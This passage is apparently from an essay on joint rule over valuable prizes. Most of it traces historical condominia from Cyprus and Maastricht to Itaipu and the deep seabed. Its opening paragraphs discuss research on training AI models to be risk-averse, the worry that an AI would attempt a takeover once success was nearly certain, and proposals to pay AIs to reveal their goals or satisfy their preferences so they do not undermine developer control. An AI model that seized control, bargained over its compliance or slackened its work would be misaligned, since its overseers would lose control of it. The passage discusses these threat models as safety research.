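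The training made the models considerably more risk-averse, but the effect was uneven. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the questions, the best Qwen models averaged 90 and 95 per cent correct, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on the original kind of question. With Gemma, direct training did at least as well, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious when the choice was close. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. Dhoot and colleagues report that in earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, caution learned with small sums carried over only partly to astronomical ones. The most important case, a real chance to take over the world, remains untested because no experiment can offer it to a model.

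Critics in the online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* worry that a cautious AI would wait to attempt a takeover until it was almost sure to succeed. An AI with linear value might try earlier and fail, which would give people a clear warning. Thornley replies that a linear AI would probably try only if it had a real chance of success, perhaps more than 1 per cent, and that people can get evidence more safely by paying a cautious AI to reveal its goals. They could give it $100 with instructions to donate the money to a particular charity, then see whether it spent the money on something else. One critic answers that a failed takeover would convince far more people than a deal made in a laboratory, which seems right but is a poor reason to build an AI more likely to attempt one.

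Some unintended AI wants may already be easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants high scores from whatever program grades its work. Its developers could give it the top score after every task unless they caught it undermining their control, with a small bonus for good work. They would look for a guaranteed reward that the AI liked as much as a 99 per cent chance of the best thing they could easily give it. An AI with no larger ambitions would then rebel only if it thought rebellion was more likely to succeed than the developers were to keep their word, give or take 1 per cent.

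Finding out what an AI wants is harder than providing it. When a Redwood Research author tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having preferences. It reluctantly chose a charity donation in one trial and rejected both options in the other. Redwood Research also warns that an AI might work less hard once it had what it wanted, and that satisfying its modest wants could free it to pursue an ambitious one.

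*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a more general objection. A person can have enough oxygen but still want to go on improving the world, so their wants as a whole have no limit. An AI with thousands of modest wants and one open-ended want would be insatiable in the same way. It would be like the ruler with the faint linear want, who is content with half of a prize of 100 but not with half of 10,000. Training an AI to be risk-averse is meant to avoid this problem by limiting how much the AI values resources, whatever it would spend them on. But even an AI that places bounded value on resources will prefer to try for the whole if it is more certain of winning than of receiving its share. Thornley and MacAskill therefore expect such deals to work mainly with AI systems that still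 have a real chance of failing to win the whole, and they hope to use those systems' work to make later, stronger ones safe.

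## Joint rule over valuable territory

Cyprus and Maastricht are two apparent counterexamples to the claim that joint rule lasts only where little is at stake. Two warring empires divided the taxes of Cyprus for nearly three centuries, and the fortress city of Maastricht had two lords for almost six centuries.

### Cyprus

Cyprus was a Byzantine province when Muʿāwiya, the Arab governor of Syria, first raided it in 649. The islanders bought peace with a yearly payment, which Arabic sources put at 7,200 gold dinars, and they paid the Byzantines a similar sum (Lynch 2016, *Cyprus and Its Legal and Historiographical Significance in Early Islamic History*). They also had to stay out of the fighting and warn the Muslims about Byzantine movements.

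Emperor Justinian II and the caliph ʿAbd al-Malik made the sharing an agreement between their empires in a treaty that historians date between 685 and 688. Zavagno (2013), in *Two hegemonies, one island*, takes the terms from the Byzantine chronicler Theophanes. The two rulers would equally divide the taxes of Cyprus, Armenia and Iberia, a country in the southern Caucasus. The caliph would also send the emperor gold, a horse and a slave every day, and Justinian would pull back the Mardaites, fighters who were raiding the caliph's lands from Lebanon. Lynch explains that ʿAbd al-Malik was fighting a civil war and did not want a foreign enemy as well.

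The empires shared the island's revenue more than its government. Most Arab troops had left by then, and Zavagno finds that local notables ran the island day to day for the Byzantines. Muslim jurists regarded it as a separate state that paid tribute under a pact. The Byzantines never accepted this view, but the two sides didn't have to settle the question as long as both were paid.

Both empires broke the agreement several times. In 691–692 Justinian tried to move the Cypriots to a new city on the Hellespont. In 743 or 744 the caliph al-Walīd II deported many of them to Syria, and his successor let them go home. Around 790 the governor of the Syrian frontier thought the Cypriots had betrayed the Muslims, perhaps by warning the Byzantines about an Arab fleet. He asked eight leading jurists whether he could make war on the islanders. Lynch reports that one wanted a harsh penalty and three would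 have made the islanders move to whichever empire they preferred. More of the jurists advised restraint than war, and the governor seems to have listened. Around 875 Emperor Basil I made Cyprus an ordinary province, but an Arab attack forced him to restore joint rule about seven years later.

The tax revenue was hardly worth fighting for. The two payments of 7,200 gold coins came to 14,400 a year, about 0.7 per cent of the roughly 2 million that the Byzantine state then collected, and the Caliphate was much richer. Muʿāwiya reportedly kept 12,000 men on the island after a second attack. His son brought them home. In the 770s the Byzantines spent about 600,000 coins a year on paying some 80,000 soldiers. At that rate, the garrison would have cost 90,000 a year to gain the other empire's 7,200. Even if the true figures were several times more favourable, the prize was well below the limit at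 which a side certain of winning would reject an equal split.

These sums leave out the value of the island's position. Öztürk (2022), in *Bizans İmparatorluğu ve İslâm Hilâfeti Arasında Paylaşılamayan Ada*, calls Cyprus an island the two empires could not share, and stresses its importance for war and trade in the eastern Mediterranean. Lynch agrees that it was a useful base for naval attacks but doubts that either side needed it enough to fight a long and costly war. Both fleets could use the island while it was neutral, so owning it outright would have added less to either empire's power than its location suggests. Öztürk also notes that the move to Baghdad in the eighth century drew the Caliphate's attention away from the sea.

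Fighting over Cyprus would also have damaged the island. On the land frontier in the Taurus mountains, the two empires emptied villages and destroyed towns so that the enemy could not use them. Zavagno finds that Cyprus had restored churches, working potteries and imports from Constantinople, Syria and Egypt, where earlier historians had seen mostly decline. Lynch suggests that neither empire may have wanted to risk this trade.

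Lauterpacht's view that only friendly states can run a condominium fits Cyprus poorly, since the two empires fought on the mainland for most of the period. They had no general peace to lose by seizing the island. They were deterred by the difficulty of taking and holding it, which fell in the tenth century, after the Caliphate had broken up and the Byzantines had retaken Crete and were conquering the coast opposite Cyprus. In 965 Emperor Nikephoros II took the whole island. Andorra also became easier to seize when Napoleon took Catalonia, and this ended joint rule there.

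The treaty with ʿAbd al-Malik also covered Armenia, but sharing broke down there within a few years, while it lasted on Cyprus. Armenia lay on the land route between the empires and supplied good cavalry, so whoever held it was better placed to invade the other. After a Byzantine defeat in 692, the Armenian princes went over to the caliph, and by about 705 he had annexed most of the country.

### Maastricht

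Maastricht guards a crossing of the river Meuse. From 1204 it had two lords, the duke of Brabant and the prince-bishop of Liège, and a charter of 1284 set out their rights. According to a local saying, one lord was no lord, and two lords were one. Each lord had his own court and officials, and residents were normally subjects of the same lord as their mothers. The two sides sent equal numbers of commissioners to hear appeals and revise the rules.

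Maastricht had perhaps 15,000 civilians in the seventeenth century, less than one per cent of the population of the Dutch Republic, but it mattered far more as a fortress than as a population centre. The Dutch besieged it for more than two months in 1632 to take it from Spain, whose king was then duke of Brabant. In 1673 Louis XIV of France arrived with about 40,000 men because he could not safely advance into the Republic with the fortress behind him. France kept it for five years before returning it to the Dutch.

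Each conqueror took the duke of Brabant's place and let the bishop of Liège keep his courts and his share of the revenue. The city therefore had two lords throughout, although one lordship changed hands by force.

This is less surprising given that the two lords did not share control of the fortress. The garrison and its governor answered only to Brabant's side, first to Spain and then to the Dutch. By taking the bishop's half as well, the Dutch would have gained some taxes and court fees, but they would have started a quarrel with a neutral prince of the Holy Roman Empire whose lands surrounded the city. The bishop could never have held the walls against a serious army. So the lords of Maastricht shared the courts and the taxes, while one of them alone held the fortress, which made its holder stronger. In the invented valley of Arle and Borne, this would be like sharing the tolls while Borne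 alone guarded the road to its capital.

French revolutionary troops took Maastricht in November 1794, and France annexed it the next year, along with Liège and the rest of the southern Netherlands. Neither lord remained in the region to insist on joint rule.

### Schleswig-Holstein

Austria and Prussia won the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark in 1864. The duchies had about a million people, equal to 5 per cent of Prussia's population and less than 3 per cent of Austria's. Kiel, in Holstein, had one of the best harbours on the Baltic, and a canal across the duchies would let warships reach the North Sea without sailing around Denmark.

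Austria and Prussia at first governed Schleswig and Holstein together. Under the Gastein Convention of August 1865, they kept joint sovereignty over both duchies, but Prussia administered Schleswig and Austria administered Holstein. Prussia also gained control of the port at Kiel and the right to build a canal and military roads across Holstein. Austria sold Prussia its rights to a third duchy, Lauenburg, for 2.5 million Danish thalers.

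Samuels sees some merit in this design. Each power ran its own duchy, so they seldom had to agree on daily business, and their shared conservatism helped them against new political movements. But neither could easily check what the other was doing, and Samuels concedes that such a condominium could work only between states that trusted each other. The two powers did not trust each other, and the Gastein arrangement lasted ten months.

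In June 1866 Austria asked the German Confederation, the league of German states, to decide the duchies' future. Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's minister-president, called this a breach of the convention and sent troops into Holstein. The small Austrian force there left without fighting, since Prussia was nearby and Austria was hundreds of kilometres away. General war began within days. Austria lost in seven weeks and gave up its rights in both duchies.

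The quick collapse of joint rule in the duchies fits the low-stakes account but is weak evidence for it, because the duchies were a small part of what Prussia was fighting for. Bismarck had made an alliance with Italy against Austria in April 1866, and the war was over which power would lead Germany. Afterwards Prussia annexed Hanover, Hesse-Kassel, Nassau and Frankfurt, which together had about three times as many people as the duchies. If Austria and Prussia had shared a worthless islet instead, Bismarck would probably have found another pretext for war, and Prussia would have ended up with the islet too.

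### Four powers, three prizes

These cases are hard to compare because the powers sharing control differ as much as the prizes. After the Second World War, however, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France jointly ruled Germany, the centre of Vienna and Spandau Prison, which held seven inmates, all at the same time.

Germany was by far the largest prize. Before the war its economy was bigger than Britain's or France's and more than two fifths the size of America's, and even in ruins it had about 65 million people. The four powers assumed supreme authority there on 5 June 1945. Each commander governed his own zone, while an Allied Control Council in Berlin decided matters that affected the whole country. The council could act only if all four members agreed.

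France was the first to use its veto heavily. It had suffered three German invasions in 70 years, and in the autumn of 1945 it blocked plans for central German departments to run such things as transport. The Americans and British fell out with the Soviet Union over reparations and merged their zones in January 1947. On 20 March 1948 the Soviet member, Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, demanded to know what the Western powers had discussed in London about a West German state. When they refused to tell him, he walked out. Joint government of Germany had lasted less than three years, and by the end of 1949 there were two German states.

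The two sides did not fight over Germany, though. A war would have been ruinous, and each side already had troops in its own part of the country, so they turned their zones into states. The low-stakes account does not cover this outcome. When fighting would be ruinous, one partner is unlikely to seize the whole prize, but both may still prefer partition. Joint rule over a valuable prize that is easy to divide can therefore end without a war.

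Austria had about a tenth of Germany's people, and its pre-war output was about 7 per cent of Germany's. Like Germany, it was divided into four zones. Vienna lay inside the Soviet zone, as Berlin did, and the four powers divided most of the city into sectors. They governed the inner city together, with a new chairman every month, and military police from all four armies patrolled it in the same car.

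This continued for ten years, through the Soviet blockade of West Berlin and the Korean War. It ended by agreement in 1955. The Soviet Union gave up the Austrian businesses and oilfields it had seized, in exchange for $150 million worth of goods and ten million tonnes of oil. All four armies left, and Austria declared itself permanently neutral. The neutrality mattered more than the payments, because neither alliance would gain Austria when the other withdrew. A neutral Germany would have been harder to trust, since it might have become strong enough to abandon its neutrality.

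The two countries differed in how they were governed as well as in value. Austria had a single elected government from late 1945. Under an agreement of June 1946, its ordinary laws took effect after 31 days unless all four powers objected. One power could therefore save an Austrian law by declining to object, whereas in Germany one power could block a decision. The Austrian rule must have spared the occupiers many quarrels. But it is doubtful that they would have accepted it for a country ten times the size, so they may have agreed to it partly because less was at stake.

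Berlin had a four-power city government much like Vienna's, but the Soviet Union withdrew from that government in June 1948. Berlin had only about twice Vienna's population, and it mattered more that control of Berlin affected the contest for Germany.

In July 1947, the four powers began holding seven convicted Nazi leaders in Spandau Prison, in the British sector of Berlin. They took turns guarding it for a month at a time. The rotation continued through the blockade and the building of the Berlin Wall. For the last two decades, Rudolf Hess was the only prisoner. The rotation ended when he died in August 1987, and the British demolished the building.

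None of the four powers stood to gain much from sole control of Spandau, but they disagreed about whether to release Hess. The Western governments came to favour it and the Soviet government refused. British soldiers could have let him out at any time, whichever power was on guard, because the prison stood in their sector. But Britain's right to be in Berlin rested on other four-power agreements, and breaking one might have encouraged the Soviet Union to break the rest. Joint control of Spandau was safe partly because a breach would have put more than the prison at risk.

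The Berlin Air Safety Centre, which managed flights into the city, lasted almost as long. Officers from the four powers worked together until the end of 1990 in the building where the Control Council had once met. Their work was important, since a collision or a misunderstanding could have started a war. But no power would have been better off directing the traffic alone, so none had a large stake in taking sole control.

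The order in which these arrangements ended fits the low-stakes account well. Mutual trust cannot explain it, because the same governments were involved in each case, and their bitter hostility over Germany extended to Vienna and Spandau in the same years.

### Neutral Moresnet

Neutral Moresnet seems to reverse the expected pattern, in which joint rule lasts only when the prize is small. In 1815 Prussia and the Netherlands could not agree on a piece of their new border near Aachen, because a rich zinc mine lay there. According to Samuels, the treaty of 1816 gave each a neighbouring village and left the mine and the hamlet beside it to both. The shared territory covered about 3.5 square kilometres. Belgium took over the Dutch share after its revolt in 1830.

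The two states kept the laws of Napoleon's empire in force and could change them only by agreement. Each appointed a commissioner, and the two commissioners later appointed a mayor. Miners who moved in remained under the criminal law of their own country. The original inhabitants, fewer than 500 people, did not have to serve in either army. Taxes were low, and the parties to a civil case could choose between a Belgian and a Prussian court.

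Joint rule worked without serious trouble for decades, while the mine was at its most productive and the population rose from a few hundred to a few thousand. The pressure on it came after the territory had lost most of its value. The ore ran out around 1885, and Samuels dates Prussia's more aggressive attitude to about 1900, when critics accused it of obstructing the administration to force a settlement.

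One explanation is that the mine was always worth more than either state could gain by annexing the district. A private company, Vieille Montagne, held the right to dig, and it would have gone on digging and selling zinc whichever state owned the ground. The treaty also contained rules for the mine that bound both governments. A state that annexed the district would have gained some tax and a little prestige, but not the ore. This fits the low-stakes account only if the stake is what a change of ruler would have brought, rather than what the territory was worth. Moresnet still contradicts the simple version, in which a valuable territory is hard to share. Someone who is free to redefine the stake after seeing the result can defend the account against almost any counterexample.

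The loss of the mine may also have weakened the arrangement directly. While the zinc lasted, both states had a reason to keep the district orderly. Afterwards they were left with the problems of a place neither fully policed, including smuggling and, briefly, a casino. The partners on the toll road of Arle and Borne likewise become less reliable when they expect the toll revenue to run out.

Prussia applied pressure only through administrative obstruction, although a company of soldiers could have occupied the whole district in a morning. The great powers, including Britain, guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, so attacking its rights in Moresnet carried a risk far greater than the land was worth. Germany accepted that risk in August 1914, when it invaded Belgium to reach France, not to gain Moresnet's zinc. The war ended joint rule. Germany annexed Moresnet in 1915, and the Treaty of Versailles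 gave it to Belgium in 1919.

### Small prizes in the Pacific

The New Hebrides, now Vanuatu, are an island chain about 1,900 kilometres east of Australia. In October 1906 Britain and France agreed to rule them jointly, mainly to keep out any third power. The islands exported copra, the dried flesh of coconuts. Their economic output in 1980 was a little over $100 million, about 0.02 per cent of Britain's.

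Britain and France duplicated much of the government. Each had a resident commissioner and a police force, and each ruled its own citizens. They governed the islanders together and paid for common services out of a joint fund. A joint court had one British judge, one French judge and a neutral one. Samuels calls this arrangement the best example of a colonial condominium and praises it for making room for local traditions. The islanders had reason to view it less favorably, since it left them without any nationality.

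The islanders' independence movement ended joint rule of the New Hebrides after 74 years. Britain wanted to leave, France was more reluctant, and they disagreed over how to deal with a secessionist revolt on the largest island in 1980. But neither tried to take the other's share, so the case counts as a success if the question is whether rivals can share territory. The islands' low value kept the peace between the rulers, and probably also made them more willing to leave once the islanders objected. Something similar happened on Canton and Enderbury, two atolls that Britain and the United States controlled jointly from 1939 until 1979, when the atolls became part of the new state of Kiribati. The Americans wanted them for airfields, and the British were interested in phosphate.

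Joint rule in Samoa lasted only ten years, even though the prize was tiny. Samoa had about 35,000 people in the 1890s. Germany, Britain and the United States shared control of it from 1889, promising to respect its independence and settling disputes by a majority vote among their representatives. The arrangement collapsed in a fight over who should be the next Samoan king, in which the powers backed different sides and their warships shelled villages. In 1899 Germany took the western islands and the United States took the eastern ones, while Britain accepted compensation elsewhere.

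Samuels argues that Samoa was never a true condominium, because none of the three powers held sovereignty. That may explain why its government was so weak, but not why the powers preferred to divide it. All three had wanted Samoa for shipping and naval purposes, and the Americans particularly wanted the harbour at Pago Pago. Once Germany and the United States could each have an island group, sharing offered them little. Samoa was worth little money, but it contained naval bases and was easy to split.

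### Value against duration

The table lists the cases by how long joint rule lasted. The figures for value are rough and use different measures because no single measure exists for all the cases.

| Prize | Joint rule | Value beside the holders' means | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht | 1204–1794, 590 years | Under 1% of the Dutch population, but a major fortress | France conquered the region |
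| Cyprus | About 688–965, 277 years | Tribute under 1% of Byzantine revenue, plus a naval base | Byzantium took the whole |
| Neutral Moresnet | 1816–1914, 98 years | A rich mine until about 1885, then very little | Germany invaded Belgium |
| New Hebrides | 1906–1980, 74 years | About 0.02% of Britain's output | Independence |
| Spandau Prison | 1947–1987, 40 years | Almost nothing | The last prisoner died |
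| Inner Vienna | 1945–1955, 10 years | Austria's output about 3% of America's before the war | Treaty and neutrality |
| Samoa | 1889–1899, 10 years | 35,000 people, with useful harbours | Partition |
| Germany | 1945–1948, under 3 years | Over 40% of America's output before the war | Partition |
| Schleswig-Holstein | 1864–1866, under 2 years | 5% of Prussia's population, with a major harbour | War between the holders |

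Germany, Spandau and the New Hebrides fit the claim that joint rule lasts only when the prize is small. Vienna fits if its rules were milder partly because Austria was small. Moresnet fits only if the prize excludes the company's ore, and Samoa does not fit. In Maastricht and Cyprus, the gain from taking the partner's half was small, although both look like exceptions when judged by their military importance.

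The duration column doesn't measure how well joint rule worked. A prison can close because its last inmate has died, and a colony may become independent even if its rulers get on well. Only two of the nine cases involved one holder taking the other's share by force for itself while the other power still existed: Byzantium in Cyprus and Prussia in the duchies. In Maastricht and Moresnet, joint rule ended as part of a much larger conquest.

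A territory's effect on military power predicts the failure of joint rule better than its income does. Armenia, Samoa, the duchies and Germany all offered the powers sharing them an advantage over each other, and none stayed shared for more than about ten years. The lords of Maastricht had left the fortress to one of them, and neutrality let both fleets use Cyprus. Neutrality also let the powers in Austria leave without strengthening a rival. But nine well-known cases, and one more from the Caucasus, are too few to separate the effect of military power from that of other differences between the cases.

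One such difference is when the arrangements began. The two that lasted longest began when overlapping lordships were ordinary. The Holy Roman Empire contained many shared towns and villages, and its courts heard disputes between their lords. By the nineteenth century, the belief in undivided sovereignty, which Samuels blames for the failure of condominia, was much stronger. That belief could explain why no later arrangement has lasted as long as Maastricht's, whatever the territory was worth. It does not explain why four modern governments could run a prison together for 40 years but a country for less than three.

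## Shared prizes that gained value after the deal

Neutral Moresnet lost most of its value while Prussia and Belgium shared it. Other shared prizes have become far more valuable, including a desert where oil was later found and a stretch of river that now powers one of the world's largest power stations. These cases are a more direct test of whether joint rule lasts only when the prize is small, because the partners agreed to share before they knew how much the prize would be worth.

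### The Saudi–Kuwaiti Neutral Zone

In December 1922 Percy Cox, the British high commissioner in Iraq, settled the desert borders between Iraq, Kuwait and Najd, the sultanate that later became Saudi Arabia. He favoured Iraq in the north and placated Najd's ruler, Ibn Saud, with about two thirds of Kuwait's territory. He also left 5,770 square kilometres between Kuwait and Najd where both would have equal rights until they reached another agreement. According to XCEPT's *Along the Kuwaiti Saudi Border Stability Is Built on Flexibility*, a history of the border, neither government paid much attention to these rights at first. Nomads grazed their herds in the shared area, and nobody had found oil there.

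Drillers struck oil in Kuwait itself in 1938. Ten years later, Kuwait sold its right to explore the Neutral Zone to an American company for $7 million up front. Saudi Arabia sold its own right to a second company in 1949 for $9.5 million. The first five wells were dry, but the sixth found oil in March 1953. The zone produced 6 million barrels in 1954 and 132 million in 1965.

Joint rule of the land did not survive this growth. The oil companies brought in workers who needed housing and permission to move around, and the 1922 agreement had no rules for any of this. In 1965 the two states agreed to split the zone, and each annexed the half next to its own territory. But they still share the oil from the whole zone equally.

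The 1965 agreement did not contain the word "sovereignty". Kuwait regarded the new line as an international border, while Saudi Arabia thought it only divided the administration of a condominium. In 2000 the two countries extended the division into the sea, but they still disagreed about what the line meant.

The disagreement began to matter when Saudi Arabia, without consulting Kuwait, granted the American company Chevron a 30-year extension of its onshore concession in Kuwait's half. Mills's *Protracted Negotiations Yield Solution to Saudi-Kuwaiti Neutral Zone Dispute* describes how Kuwait then refused visas to Chevron's employees and tried to take the land under its offices for a refinery. Saudi Arabia closed the offshore fields in October 2014, officially because of pollution, and the onshore fields shut down in May 2015.

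The fields could produce about 500,000 barrels a day. At $55 a barrel, roughly the average price during the halt, each country's half was worth about $5 billion a year before costs. That was about 4 per cent of Kuwait's economic output and less than 1 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Saudi Arabia could also pump more from other fields to make up the loss, while Kuwait could do so only by overworking its largest field. Saudi Arabia, the stronger partner, could therefore wait more easily, even though the two had equal shares.

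Saudi Arabia and Kuwait settled their dispute in December 2019. Each accepted the other's full sovereignty in its own half and promised not to obstruct the other's oil company. Chevron kept its concession but had to move its offices out of Kuwait's half within five years. Production resumed in 2020, and in 2022 the two national companies agreed to develop an offshore gas field together, although Iran claims part of it. In 2026 the war with Iran, a cause outside the partnership, cut Kuwait's total oil output to less than a fifth of its pre-war level, as Arab News' *Kuwait capable of restoring 80% of production within a month, KPC says* (2026) reported.

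XCEPT credits the peace to a flexible arrangement, in which the border is fixed for government but open for oil, and to both sides' willingness to leave awkward questions vague. But that vagueness also allowed the quarrel. Mills is less impressed, pointing out that resolving a "relatively trivial dispute" took five years, the attention of both countries' leaders and strong American encouragement. The arrangement may next be tested when Chevron's concession runs out around 2039.

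So Saudi Arabia and Kuwait divided the land and shared only the revenue. The prize's growth ended joint rule in the strict sense, but Kuwait, the weaker partner, still has its half of a prize worth billions. Saudi Arabia could have overrun Kuwait's half of the zone at almost any time, but it would have risked a response from Britain at first and from the United States later. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months, and Saudi Arabia fought on Kuwait's side.

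Cox's settlement of 1922 also created a second neutral zone by leaving 7,044 square kilometres between Najd and Iraq undivided. This zone never produced oil, yet Saudi Arabia and Iraq agreed to partition it in 1981, which makes it harder to attribute the partition of the oil-rich zone to oil. Joint rule did last 16 years longer in the second zone, so oil may have hastened the end of an arrangement that modern states would have given up anyway.

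### The Oregon Country

In 1818 Britain and the United States both claimed the Oregon Country, which ran from the Rocky Mountains to the Pacific and from Spanish California to Russian Alaska. They could not agree on a border, so they left the territory open to traders and settlers from both countries for ten years. In 1827 they extended the agreement indefinitely, but either could end it with a year's notice. They set up no common government and did not consult the Native peoples who lived there.

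At first the prize was beaver fur, and the Hudson's Bay Company, a British trading firm, soon dominated the trade. It could not legally keep American trappers out, so in the 1820s it told its men to trap all the beaver south and east of the Columbia River so that Americans would have no reason to come. Sharing the country gave the company a motive to destroy beaver that a sole owner would have wanted to preserve.

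By the 1840s beaver were scarce and hatmakers had turned to silk, but Oregon's farmland had become attractive to settlers. About 900 Americans arrived by wagon in 1843, and by 1846 more than 5,000 lived there, compared with several hundred British subjects. The American settlers created a provisional government, which the Hudson's Bay Company joined in 1845 to protect its property. Both countries had an equal right to settle, but far more Americans than Britons wanted to move there, so the United States gained most of the actual control. Unlike the beaver, the farmland strengthened the United States in the contest for the rest of the territory.

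President James Polk claimed the whole Oregon Country, up to Alaska, and in the spring of 1846 gave Britain the year's notice required to end joint occupation. In June the two governments signed a treaty that drew the border along the 49th parallel, which the United States had first proposed in 1818, and left all of Vancouver Island to Britain. Britain had wanted the border to follow the Columbia River, so it gave up most of what is now western Washington.

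War would have been very expensive for both countries. The United States had just gone to war with Mexico, and Britain's mills depended on American cotton. The Hudson's Bay Company had already moved its main depot to Vancouver Island, so Britain had less to defend on the Columbia. Growth ended joint rule here too, but the two countries divided the territory without fighting, and the notice clause gave them time to bargain before either broke the agreement.

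The treaty left it unclear which channel the border followed through the San Juan Islands. In 1859 an American settler on one of them shot a pig belonging to the Hudson's Bay Company, and both countries sent troops. They agreed to occupy the island jointly, with no more than 100 soldiers each. The joint occupation lasted until 1872, when the German emperor, acting as arbitrator, awarded the islands to the United States. The two powers had recently divided a region bigger than France, and they shared the island for 12 years without trouble, as the low-stakes account would predict.

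### The dam at Itaipu

The Itaipu dam is harder to reconcile with the idea that joint rule lasts only when the prize is small. Brazil and Paraguay own the dam equally, although Brazil has more than 30 times as many people, and the plant is among the most productive power stations ever built.

The partnership between Brazil and Paraguay grew out of a border dispute. In 1965 Brazilian troops occupied a strip of land that Paraguay also claimed, near the Guaíra falls on the Paraná river. The next year the two governments agreed to study the river's potential for hydroelectricity and to divide any power equally. Their treaty of 1973 made this stretch of the river a condominium and created a company to build and run a dam there. The reservoir later flooded the falls and much of the disputed land, which left less territory to dispute.

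Each state put $50 million into the company, and Paraguay borrowed its share from a Brazilian bank. Almost all the rest of the money was debt, mostly Brazilian. The first turbines began producing power in 1984. The finished plant has 20 turbines with a combined capacity of 14,000 megawatts. Half generate at the frequency of Brazil's grid and half at the frequency of Paraguay's.

Brazil and Paraguay own the plant equally, but Brazil has always used more of its power. The treaty entitles each country to half and requires it to sell the other whatever it doesn't need. For decades Paraguay needed only a small part of its half and could sell the rest only to Brazil, so Brazil got most of the plant's power. Brazil already had much of what sole ownership would have brought it, and most later disputes have been about how much it should pay. In 2009 it agreed to triple the compensation for Paraguay's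 unused power, from about $120 million a year to $360 million.

The prize grew again in 2023, when the company finished paying off the construction debt, which had been taking about $2 billion a year. That year the two countries also became free to revise the treaty's Annex C, which governs the plant's finances. Paraguay wanted to keep the tariff high and use the surplus for public spending, while Brazil wanted cheaper electricity. In 2024 they compromised on a tariff of $19.28 a month per kilowatt of capacity until the end of 2026.

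At that price, about 12,000 megawatts of contracted capacity bring in about $2.8 billion a year. This equals about 6 per cent of Paraguay's economic output but just over 0.1 per cent of Brazil's. The dam also supplies more than four fifths of Paraguay's electricity and less than a tenth of Brazil's.

The tariff moves money between the partners because they use different amounts of power. Suppose Brazil takes 70 per cent of the power and the two split any surplus equally. Raising the tariff by $1 brings in an extra $144 million a year. Brazilian consumers pay $101 million of that and Brazil gets back only $72 million, so Paraguay gains $29 million. If Paraguay used its full half of the power, a higher tariff would not transfer any money between them.

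Paraguay's demand for power is rising. Fantin (2026), in *Como o acordo EUA-Paraguai em Itaipu afeta a energia no Brasil*, explains that Paraguay's partnership with American companies on artificial intelligence will reduce the power available to Brazil. That may settle the argument about the price but start another about who gets the power, since Brazil has long relied on Paraguay's unused share.

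The renegotiation has been slow. Paraguay suspended talks in April 2025 after learning that Brazil's intelligence agency had spied on its officials. Silva (2026) reported in *Paraguay's Power Utility Plans 22% Investment Cut; Itaipú Dam Talks Paused* that talks were again on hold in September 2026 and that Paraguay's electricity utility planned to invest 22 per cent less the next year. Brazil's elections in October made a lasting deal harder. Pedro Ferreira, a former member of Itaipu's board, told Bogarín (2026) in *Itaipú* that the new Congress would reject any revision of Annex C that Paraguay signed with President Lula. A president who can't bind the legislature has a commitment problem, even when both governments want an agreement.

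The two sides then separated the issues, planning to set a tariff by the end of the year and leave Annex C until 2027, as 5Días' *Itaipú definirá su tarifa antes del 31 de diciembre con Brasil* reported in November. At their first meeting, on 4 December, Lula and Paraguay's representative agreed to close a tariff deal, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula e Aillana se encontram 1ª vez e concordam em fechar acordo* (2026). They also discussed the return of a cannon that Brazil took in the Paraguayan War of the 1860s, which killed a large part of Paraguay's population.

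Brazil and Paraguay have kept joint ownership for more than 50 years, while the prize has grown from nothing to billions of dollars a year. Brazil could occupy the dam, but taking all of Paraguay's half of the revenue would add only about 0.06 per cent to Brazil's output. It would also risk damage to a plant that powers its industrial south-east and a serious quarrel with the rest of South America. The prize is small for Brazil because the country is so large, while Paraguay, which has far more to gain relative to its size, could not take the dam.

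### The deep seabed

No state owns the seabed beyond national waters. Parts of it hold potato-sized lumps of rock, called nodules, that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly declared this seabed the common heritage of mankind, and the 1982 law of the sea convention put its minerals under an International Seabed Authority in Jamaica. About 170 parties belong to the Authority. No member may claim any part of this seabed, and a company needs a contract with the Authority and a sponsoring member state to mine there.

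The convention also contains a version of the rule that one child cuts the cake and the other chooses. A company from a rich country can propose an area large enough for two mines of equal value. The Authority picks one half to reserve for developing countries or its own mining enterprise. Since the company doesn't know which half it will get, it has no reason to divide the area unfairly.

Governments negotiated these rules when many people expected mining to begin soon. Metal prices then fell and most companies lost interest. The United States rejected the convention in 1982, partly over its limits on production and the forced transfer of technology. Other members removed those provisions in 1994, but the Senate never approved American membership. The members could wait because nobody was about to start mining.

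Interest returned as battery makers looked for nickel and cobalt. The Authority had 8 exploration contracts in 2010 and about 30 by the early 2020s. In 2021 the Pacific state of Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of the Canada-based Metals Company, used a clause that gave the Authority's members two years to finish the rules for commercial mining. They missed the deadline, partly because a growing number wanted a pause to protect seabed life.

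On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American licences for mining in international waters under a 1980 law. The Metals Company applied within a week. The United States argues that mining there is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and that it never signed this freedom away. The Authority and many of its members, including China, reply that the common heritage principle now binds everyone. The opinion article *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* (James, 2026) describes the American route as a way for companies to bypass the protections agreed at the United Nations.

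Other companies have followed. In June, Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026) reported that a second company had cleared an early step towards exploring the Pacific seabed. American officials certified The Metals Company's application to explore, and on 30 September two conservation groups sued the officials for withholding documents from the public. A press release from one of the groups, the Center for Biological Diversity, calls the certification the first of its kind since Trump took office (*Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November The Metals Company said that a decision on both an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit was likely by mid-December (*The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, Marine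 Technology News, 2026).

The United States was never a partner, so this is not a case of a partner breaking away when the prize became valuable. It had already issued its own exploration licences in 1984. The change is that a company whose subsidiaries hold contracts from the Authority is now seeking permission from a non-member government. The members have so far kept joint administration.

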